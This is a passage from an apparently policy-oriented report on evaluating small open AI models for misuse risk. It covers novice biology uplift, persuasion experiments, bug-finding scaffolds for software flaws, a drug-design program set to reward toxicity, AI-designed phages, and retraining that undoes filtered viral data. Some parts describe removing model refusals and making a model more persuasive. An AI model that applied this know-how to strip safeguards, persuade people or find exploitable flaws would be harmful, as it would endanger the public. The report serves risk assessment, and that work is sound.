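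There is little public evidence on the general-purpose small models of 2026. Muse Glimmer scored below the much larger Kimi K3 on all of Meta's chemistry and biology tests, so a small model could improve and still be behind models that people with enough hardware can already download.

### Why a score is not uplift

CWM did about as well as experts on the virology test, but that doesn't mean a beginner using CWM could do an expert's work. Measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to the person using it, requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

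Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They worked on computer-based tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. In one condition they could use the internet but no language models, and in the other they also had leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

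Average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement, which is slightly larger than the ratio of the two percentages because it is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Most participants (89.6%) gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

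The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to them scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate how well a user will do with its help.

How much a model helps also depends on what other resources the person has. On a long virology design task, every participant received the key scientific paper, and there was no clear difference between those without models, who scored 58.2%, and those with them, who scored 53.4%. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so the result is less reliable than the others. Still, it fits the idea that much of a model's help comes from finding the right source.

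No one in the study did laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory, and that developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark without improving the underlying ability.

The study also provides little evidence about small models. The models that Zhang and colleagues name are all closed, and their developers don't publish parameter counts. No published biology trial seems to have given novices a model that fits on one graphics card. A small model might help a novice less than a larger one with the same test scores, because it gets more facts wrong and a novice would have trouble noticing. In the study, participants who had models were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely certain of an answer.

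### Persuasion, tested on people

Persuasion researchers have tested much smaller models on people, starting at half a billion parameters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A model's effect is the difference in final rating between the people who talked with it and a control group who had no such conversation.

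Persuasion rose slightly with scale, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, it rose by 1.83 points.

Post-training could affect persuasiveness more than model size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points and its August 2024 version by 8.62, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

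Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make a small model more persuasive. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. They succeeded by having the model write at least 12 possible replies at every turn, while a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This is the previous section's method of repeated attempts, with a checker for persuasion instead of code. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

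By the 1.83-point rule, a 50-fold increase in training compute would produce roughly the same gain. That is about the difference in compute between Llama 3.1 8B and the 405-billion-parameter version. But the gain depended on the second model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. Someone copying the method would need similar data, and either OpenAI's fine-tuning service or an open model that could do the same job. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test an open model in that role.

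A small model's poor memory for facts seems to do little to limit how persuasive it is. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per claim, but the claims did not have to be true. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to make up information made it less accurate and no more persuasive.

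The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation about politics. Outside a survey, most people would probably end the conversation. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The models are also old now, and the small models of 2026 may well persuade better, since developers have trained them far more.

### Reading a low score and a high one

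A low score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on which version of the model the developer tested. If the developer tested only the released model, as Meta did with CWM, the score is a lower bound on capability, and a zero may only reflect refusals. A low score after worst-case fine-tuning is much stronger evidence. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b extra training in fixing protocols and it still fell short of experts, so an attacker with similar resources would probably have struggled too. This evidence goes out of date as tools and training methods improve, and it covers only the skill that the developer tested. A low persuasion score is weaker evidence, because picking the best of 12 replies increased a small model's persuasive effect by half.

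How to respond to a high score depends on the test. Several open models passed 80% on WMDP-Bio in 2025, so another model doing so adds little new information. Matching experts on laboratory troubleshooting is more serious, but it does not prove uplift. Tse and colleagues distinguish red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Expert-level troubleshooting from a model that fits on one graphics card is a yellow line. A developer who sees it should withhold the weights and run a trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, with one group using the altered model and another using the best open model that already runs on the same hardware.

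## Testing the ability to find and exploit software flaws

A small model can match a much larger one at one part of an attack on software and fail at the next. Such an attack has at least four parts. The attacker first has to scan a codebase, which may contain tens of thousands of files, for code that deserves a closer look, and then identify what is wrong with it. Most suspected flaws turn out not to be real, so the attacker also has to rule out false alarms. Finally, the attacker has to build an exploit, a program or input that makes use of the flaw. Defenders do the same work until the last step, when they write a fix instead.

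Much of the evidence on small models comes from a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The company reported that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its main examples included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, two free operating systems. If models that anyone can download could do the same work, restricting Mythos would protect much less.

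### Eight models and two known flaws

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws, tested this within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, explains that the company extracted the function (a self-contained block of code) containing each flaw and gave it to eight models, most of them small or cheap. The models got some background on the code and answered once, without using tools or running the code.

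All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b. The faulty code copies data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits, which is a very common programming error. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and finding it requires reasoning about how the computer compares very large numbers. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the full chain of mistakes behind it.

AISLE had not yet checked whether the models could recognise safe code. After a reader reported that gpt-oss-20b still saw a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, the company gave the repaired version to most of the models, usually three times each. It had also tried a short Java program that looks open to a well-known attack but isn't:

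| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Repaired code judged safe | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) | Harmless Java code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | found | 0 of 3 | C | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | found | 0 of 1 | B+ | no |
| Qwen3 32B | found | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | found | 3 of 3 | A+ | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | found | 0 of 3 | B- | 4 of 4 |
| Kimi K2 | found | 0 of 3 | A- | yes |
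| Codestral 2508 | found | 1 of 3 | D | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | found | — | C+ | no |

Model size predicts these results poorly. DeepSeek R1 is far larger than gpt-oss-20b but was no better at recognising the repaired code. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but called the faulty OpenBSD code robust. Of OpenAI's two models, the larger did better on the repaired code and the OpenBSD flaw but failed on the Java program, which gpt-oss-20b got right.

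Three runs are very few, though. A model that recognised the repaired code only 37% of the time would still get all three right about one time in 20.

Memorisation doesn't explain the gpt-oss results on the two operating systems, because those models' training data ends in June 2024, long before Anthropic announced the flaws. Future models' training data may well include descriptions of both flaws, so developers need to test those models on different ones.

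False alarms matter because serious flaws are rare. In a forum discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter counted 12 false alarms in 18 runs on the repaired code. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags it along with two-thirds of the others, someone would have to read up to 667 reports to find the real one. The false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary code than for a function that recently had a serious flaw, but even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false reports for every real one.

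### The case against AISLE's conclusion

Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses), sets out several objections.

AISLE made the task easier by giving the models the relevant function, so they didn't have to search for it, and its OpenBSD prompt also told them which comparisons to consider. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole project and a prompt that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an unguided scan, but argues that any good scanning system narrows the search before a model examines code closely, and that Anthropic's does so by ranking files by how likely they are to contain interesting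 bugs.

According to the essay, the FreeBSD flaw was also the easier of the two. Anthropic had called it "relatively straightforward" and the OpenBSD flaw "quite subtle". The fact that all eight models found the easier flaw is therefore weak evidence that they could find the kind that people and older tools have missed for decades because it is hard to understand.

AISLE described FreeBSD's defences to the models and asked how an attacker might get past them, but nobody there built an exploit either. Seven graded answers were reasonable outlines, though gpt-oss-20b got the lowest grade, a B, and named some functions that don't exist. When AISLE added a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome, none of the models found the same solution. Several proposed others, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on having a frontier model, but he considers building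 them less important for defenders.

Attackers need to be able to exploit flaws, and even the strongest models differ widely in this ability. The forum essay cites ExploitBench, which asks models to build exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Mythos Preview reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one or two, although the two models did about equally well on most other cyber tests. A small model's success at spotting a flaw is therefore weak evidence that it could exploit one.

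AISLE also has a commercial reason to play down Mythos. The Next Web reports that the company markets a product called Snapshot as about ten times more cost-efficient than frontier models such as Mythos. This is a reason to check AISLE's results closely, though it doesn't make them wrong. Readers can check them because AISLE published the prompts and full answers.

### Semgrep's less guided test

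Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's method. In *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), it gave five larger models the entire file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3.6-plus, and each had eight attempts per file.

None of the models fully identified the flaw in either the OpenBSD or the FreeBSD file. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned it. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD file, naming the right function and describing part of the problem in two attempts.

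The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, and Qwen 3.6-plus did nearly as well. On the OpenBSD function, Opus identified all three parts of the problem once and two parts the other seven times, while Gemini missed it every time. The forum essay says the models mostly failed even at this easier task, which is a harsher judgement than Semgrep's score tables support.

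The two companies' findings are therefore compatible. Isolating the code made the job much easier for frontier models as well, and Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a language model examines it. The companies disagree about how much credit a model deserves for spotting a flaw after something else has chosen where to look. Semgrep did not test any model that fits on a consumer graphics card, so its results do not measure how far a small model would fall behind without that help.

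### A simple scanner for whole codebases

AISLE had by then responded to the complaint about isolated code. About a week after the Mythos announcement, Fort published nano-analyzer, an open-source scanner that examines every file in three steps. First, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. Second, the model uses the briefing to look for common kinds of flaw. Third, it reviews each suspected flaw several times, with a tool for searching the rest of the code, and a final pass determines whether to keep it. The scanner never runs the code it examines, and the model doesn't choose where to look.

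With this scanner, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in two out of three runs, starting from the whole 1,653-line file. It did not report the flaw in any of three runs on the repaired version, although it had raised a false alarm every time AISLE simply asked it about the repaired function. The weights were identical, so the briefing and the repeated review probably explain the improvement. Qwen3 32B did worse, finding the flaw once in three runs and reporting it once in the repaired file.

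AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system (about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code). The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of reports remained after the automatic review. AISLE's researchers examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports with AI coding assistants and found that several described real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the same part of the kernel as the Mythos flaw. Another finding was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

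These results are better than the isolated functions could provide, because AISLE found bugs that nobody had reported. But the kernel scan used GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest closed model in OpenAI's range at the time. AISLE tested small open models only on files it already knew contained a flaw. gpt-oss-20b found the 26-year-old error three times out of three when given the file containing it, and Qwen3 32B found it twice.

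Fort acknowledges that the scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had discovered earlier with its full system, and expects it to miss many of the more complicated ones. As the forum essay notes, AISLE doesn't claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

Other researchers have found that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes reproducing Mythos's published findings, and discovering new zero-days, with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This supports Fort's argument about systems, but GLM 5.1 is far too large to run on a gaming card.

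Larger models can use better scaffolds too. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its own models search 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents that shared information found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but used about four times as many tokens. A better scaffold can therefore make a small model more dangerous without narrowing the gap between it and frontier models.

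### An independent trial on two small models

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar describes running AISLE's scanner with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, both of which fit on one consumer graphics card. The scans covered about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contained the Mythos flaw. Most of the runs used online copies of the models, and the total cost was about $12. The researcher sells a course on this kind of work.

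Both models seemed to miss the flaw on the full scan. Gemma reported a safety check that the code didn't contain and dismissed the problem. gpt-oss-20b identified the flaw but was inconsistent about it during the review, so the scanner filed it as uncertain.

Both models had appeared incapable after a single run, but they usually succeeded when the relevant steps were repeated. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, including five by a copy compressed to 4 bits and run locally. gpt-oss-20b kept its finding in 11 of 14 repeat reviews.

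False alarms were harder to fix. Gemma's original scan produced 30 reports, and when clearbluejar read them all, only one described a real defect, an unrelated bug. The 21 reports from gpt-oss-20b were similarly poor. clearbluejar then added a step in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's list to five reports and gpt-oss-20b's to four. The step also kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five tests, but clearbluejar had to supply that finding separately because Gemma's 30 reports didn't include it.

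The trial also tested models on the faulty and repaired code without hints. Qwen3.5 35B, gpt-oss-20b and a version of Gemma 4 26B with its refusals removed all told the two apart. Gemma 4 31B wrongly flagged the repaired code at first but cleared it in all six repeats. A false alarm in one run, like a miss, may therefore be partly due to chance.

At Gemma's original rate, a kernel of 35,000 files would produce about 21,000 reports, and the extra step would cut them to 3,500. At the same speed, the scan would take about 700 hours. These figures are probably too high, because the selected files handle data from the network and may be flagged more often than most. They still show how hard it is to extend a good result on 50 files to a whole kernel.

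### What these tests leave open

None of these tests had a small open model scan an entire large codebase and produce a list short enough for one person to check. None had a small model find the OpenBSD flaw without being told where to look, or turn any flaw into a working exploit. AISLE gave its models no tools for building an exploit, so its tests don't show whether they could build one.

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b found that the modified model fell short of High capability in cybersecurity. This is consistent with AISLE's results, because recognising a flaw in code that someone else has selected is much easier than carrying out an attack. But OpenAI did that test in 2025, and people have since built better scaffolds for the same weights.

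No one measured how much a small model would help a beginner, either. Experts designed the scanner's prompts and judged its reports. An attacker with those skills might save a lot of time, but a beginner could spend weeks on false alarms. Researchers have also built prototype malware that calls an open model running locally, so there is no online service that might notice the requests.

Progress at building exploits would also help with the earlier steps. Semgrep notes that a working exploit proves a flaw is real, so a small model that could build and run one would have a reliable way to check its findings, which makes repeated attempts useful.

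A developer should therefore test each step separately, using the best public scaffold and a version of the model with its refusals removed. The flaws in the test should have been discovered after the model's training data ended, and each flawed file should be paired with a fixed version. For scanning, the most useful figure is the number of reports a person has to read for each real flaw. Testing exploits requires more care and an isolated computer, but skipping it leaves the most dangerous step untested.

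Special training could also change the results. *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Cisco's Antares models, which search for bugs on a user's own machine. Cisco claims that they beat Gemini and GPT-class systems and cost far less to run. The company is assessing its own models, and even if the claim is right, finding bugs is only part of an attack.

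### How far behind the leading open models are

Larger open models have advanced much further. In October 2026, Epoch AI used an index it calls the Cyber ECI to estimate that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

GLM-5.3, the successor to the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, is not a small model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, independent testing ranks it level with the top open-weight model. Z.AI trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench.

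Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so it didn't have to discover the flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say it worked autonomously in a controlled setting, against a browser with over 200 million users.

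Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar estimate of the lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same while the ability available to everyone had risen.

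That ability can become useful quite suddenly. The security company XBOW told CyberScoop that cheaper models such as GLM-5.2 had tended to get lost on long hacking tasks six months earlier, but that by August they could complete many of them and were cheap enough to run repeatedly. None of the models that XBOW named fits on one consumer graphics card, but small models could become able to do this later.

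Epoch AI's and AISI's lag estimates are for the leading open models, not small ones. On Epoch AI's general index, the small Qwen 3.5 Flash was about six months further behind the frontier than the average open model. If the same difference applied to cyber skill, the best small models of October 2026 would be about a year behind, roughly level with closed models from autumn 2025. Small models would then reach the level of Mythos Preview in about spring 2027. This is a guess based on general scores. Small models could get there later because they are weak at long tasks, or sooner with security training like Z.AI's.

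## Judging small models built for biology and chemistry

Biologists and chemists also use AI models that learn from molecules, proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. A genome model continues a string of DNA letters much as a language model continues a sentence. It can propose a gene that has never existed, though it can't explain a laboratory method to a beginner. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that existing AI rules focus on refusals and content filters, which suit chatbots. Refusals don't apply to most biological models, because users don't give them requests in words.

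The capabilities of a biology or chemistry model depend mostly on its training data and its objective, the score that training or a later search tries to raise. A tiny model trained on toxicity measurements may be more useful for designing a toxin than a very large one trained only on plant genomes. Parameter count was therefore never a good guide to how dangerous these models are, even when it worked fairly well for chatbots.

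### A drug-design program with its goal reversed

In 2022 the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed how much a program's objective matters. It had built a small program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules and scores them using other models' predictions. Urbina and colleagues explain, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Using Artificial Intelligence Drug Discovery to Design Chemical Weapons*, that MegaSyn normally rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, the team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead.

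In under six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that passed the company's toxicity threshold. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the molecules included the nerve agent VX and new compounds that might be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

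The change did not make the program larger, so a review based on size would have given the same result for both versions.

The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic, and nobody made or tested them. A search for the highest predicted toxicity will also turn up molecules that the model gets wrong. The results included VX, which suggests that some predictions were right, but VX was already known. Anyone seeking a new poison would still have had to work out which of the new compounds were truly dangerous and how to make one safely.

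### Genome models that designed working viruses

Three years later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University made and tested their models' designs for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. The models, Evo and Evo 2, learn to predict the next letter of DNA. According to a comparison by the chipmaker NVIDIA, Evo has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters, while Evo 2 has either 7 or 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion letters.

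The researchers chose ΦX174, a phage that kills *E. coli*, because its genome is short, with 5,386 letters and 11 genes. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) explains that the original Evo models could generate phage-like DNA but were hard to steer towards one kind of phage, so the team fine-tuned them on 14,466 sequences from the same viral family. The models then generated thousands of candidate genomes, and separate software discarded those that lacked expected features.

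The team made and tested 285 of the remaining designs, and 16 produced working phages. Each phage differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and 13 contained mutations not found in any known natural sequence. Mixtures of the new phages overcame three strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. Researchers hope to use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

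The result came only partly from the models. As with the code scanners in the previous section, it also depended on the software around them and on experts who knew what to look for. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the phage researcher Simon Jackson notes that half of the working phages had picked up further mutations, so natural evolution probably helped to refine the designs.

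Still, the models were small. The fine-tuned versions have about 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, and Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* reports that anyone can download them. *Evo 2* also comes in a 20-billion-parameter version that, according to its project page, performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter one. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the phage study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. ΦX174 is among the simplest viruses known, and biologists have studied it for decades.

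### Leaving dangerous viruses out of the data

The training data for Evo and Evo 2 excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution in 2024 with ESM3, a protein model. It kept the largest version (98 billion parameters) closed and trained the open version (1.4 billion) without viral proteins or listed toxins.

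The filter on Evo 2 appeared to work very well in the released model, but the model's weights are open, so anyone can train it further. When researchers prompted the released model for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. The Arc Institute's statement that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" also describes the released model.

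In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) applied their test suite, BioRiskEval, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The suite measures three abilities.

The first ability is predicting the DNA of viruses that infect humans. Wei and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the real sequence. They retrained Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses but left out one species. Within 50 training steps, or less than an hour on one high-end processor, perplexity on that species fell to the same level as on the harmless DNA in Evo 2's original training data.

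The filter worked better when the missing viruses were less closely related to the ones in the new data. In one viral family, 1,000 training steps cut the average perplexity on a missing genus (a group of related species) by about 20%, which still left it above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Someone trying to restore the ability would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of the virus of interest, but not on that exact virus.

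The second ability is predicting how mutations affect a virus. The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Retraining raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak. ESM 2, an open protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses, did only about as well. The filter had therefore removed a weak ability that people could already get by downloading another model.

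Much of this did not require retraining. Wei and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from the numbers inside a model, to Evo 2 without changing its weights. The probe reached 0.159 on nearly the same set of mutations. The model already contained the information, although its output barely reflected it.

The third test used a probe to predict how lethal different influenza strains are in mice. Its best correlation was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between strains. This is the most worrying of the three results, but part of the signal is probably simple enough for almost any model to pick up, because the same method applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.26. The data also covered only one kind of virus. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's abilities are limited and "not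 readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

Filtering seems to have been less effective here than in O'Brien and colleagues' language models, which resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed material. The two studies measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that related viruses share much of their DNA, whereas a textbook fact about one virus often can't be worked out from facts about another.

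A model may also learn about viruses without being trained on any. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *ViroBench* that AIDO.DNA-7B classified viruses well even though its developers had not trained it on them. They suggest that it learned from the remains of ancient viruses in the genomes of other organisms. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* quotes Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, on whether a model would need data on a particular pandemic virus to recreate it or could extrapolate from other viral genomes. Nobody knows, and extrapolation would be much harder to guard against.

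Filtering is still worth doing because it takes the developer little effort, makes the released model useless for casual misuse, and forces a serious attacker to find data and retrain the model. But a claim that a biological model is safe because of its training data should be tested on a retrained version of the model, just as a chatbot's safety claim should. The test should also include probes, which may reveal an ability that doesn't appear in the model's ordinary output.

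### Whether larger genome models do better on viruses

ViroBench also provides the broadest evidence on size. Ye and colleagues tested 66 models on 58,314 viral sequences. In the classification tasks, a model had to place a virus in its taxonomic groups or predict what kind of organism it infects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare categories as much weight as common ones. These are some of the results for viruses from genera that did not appear in the training set for the task:

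| Model | Parameters | Viruses in original training data | Classifying all viruses | Predicting hosts of RNA viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenomeOcean-4B | 4 billion | many kinds | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | 7 billion | none | 69.9 | 62.9 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | phages only | 58.5 | 79.8 |
| ViroHyena-253M | 253 million | many kinds | 51.0 | 40.7 |
| Evo | 7 billion | phages only | 40.0 | 67.4 |
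| ViroHyena-1M | about 1 million | many kinds | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Genos-10B | 10 billion | none | 18.1 | 40.1 |

Size says very little about how models from different families will perform. Genos-10B has more than twice as many parameters as GenomeOcean-4B but scored about 53 points lower at classifying viruses. Ye and colleagues also trained a much older kind of network from scratch, and it scored 66.1, higher than the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2. They conclude that the range of organisms in the training data matters more than scale.

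Researchers built the small ViroHyena models to test whether better training data could raise a small model's score. They trained the models on only 216 million DNA letters from viruses, humans and many other species. The smallest model, with 436,000 parameters, averaged 39.3 across the classification tasks. HyenaDNA, the larger model whose design it copied, averaged 23.5. Better data therefore raised the average score by 67.5%, even though the new model was smaller.

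Size still matters in two cases. The two ViroHyena models in the table were trained on the same data, and the larger one did 15 points better at classifying viruses, though slightly worse at predicting the hosts of RNA viruses. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 was the best pre-trained model in the main results at predicting the hosts of RNA viruses, even though phages were the only viruses in its training data. Ye and colleagues credit its scale. This resembles the pattern for chatbots, where size is a fair guide to capability within a family but a poor one between families.

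These classification tasks don't measure danger directly, and recognising a virus is useful for public health. ViroBench also tested whether models could complete viral genes from an opening fragment. Evo 2 did best, but only 1.4% of its short completions and 0.05% of its long ones passed a basic check that the gene was readable from start to finish. The ViroHyena model with 253 million parameters reached 1.0% on the short genes. The researchers compared the predicted shapes of 1,143 generated proteins with the real ones, and 22 had a broadly similar fold. Unlike the phage designers, Ye and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for one type of virus or filter the results, so these figures show what general models do without expert help.

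### An index of the riskiest tools

The most systematic attempt to rank biological AI tools by danger is a Global Risk Index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and genome design. It narrowed these to 367 with potentially advanced abilities, then chose 57 of them for full assessment.

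RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern. Another 15 were rated "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57, but that percentage doesn't apply to biological tools in general, since the team picked the 57 from among the most advanced. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index rates tools by their misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. Open tools are more available, so openness itself may have helped to put some tools in the Red group, raising the share of that group that is open.

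Parameter count is not one of the three criteria. Manlangit and colleagues also note that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. There are good reasons to withhold the names, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking how large the 13 tools are. Zakaria says that people can develop many biological tools with modest computing power and public data, and that the 57 finalists came from 24 countries. Controls on exporting advanced chips would therefore do little to limit such tools.

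### A lower compute threshold for biology

President Biden's 2023 executive order took account of this difference. Its interim reporting threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute for most models, but 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The phage designs show how such a threshold would have worked. Using the rule of about six operations per parameter for each token, and counting each DNA letter as a token, the original Evo took

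6 × 7 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22

operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The largest Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24, some 20 times more than the threshold. The order would have covered the largest Evo 2 but missed Evo, although the researchers designed phages with a fine-tuned version of Evo as well. MegaSyn would have escaped too, because it worked with molecules instead of biological sequences and was far too small.

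The lower threshold was better than applying the chatbot threshold to everything, which would have missed every model in this group. But it still relied on the assumption that danger rises with compute. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts the capability and risk of these models. ViroBench gives some reason to doubt that it predicts them well, at least when comparing models from different families.

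The biological threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it has had no direct successor. California's SB 53 sets a single high threshold, with no lower one for biology. Scientific American's August 2026 article describes the phage researchers' safety measures as largely voluntary. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds research on biological safeguards, told the magazine that developers "aren't required to" release these models responsibly and often lack official guidance.

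Some proposals to fill the gap focus on data instead of compute. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues recommend tiered restrictions on access to data that would teach a model how to make viruses more transmissible, more deadly or better able to evade immunity. The tiers would resemble the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University go further in a commentary on the phage paper, arguing that nobody should use such data to generate the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* summarises their commentary.

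These proposals fit the evidence better than a limit on size or compute would, but they would do little about data that are already public. Wei and colleagues did all their retraining with public data.

### From a design to something that works

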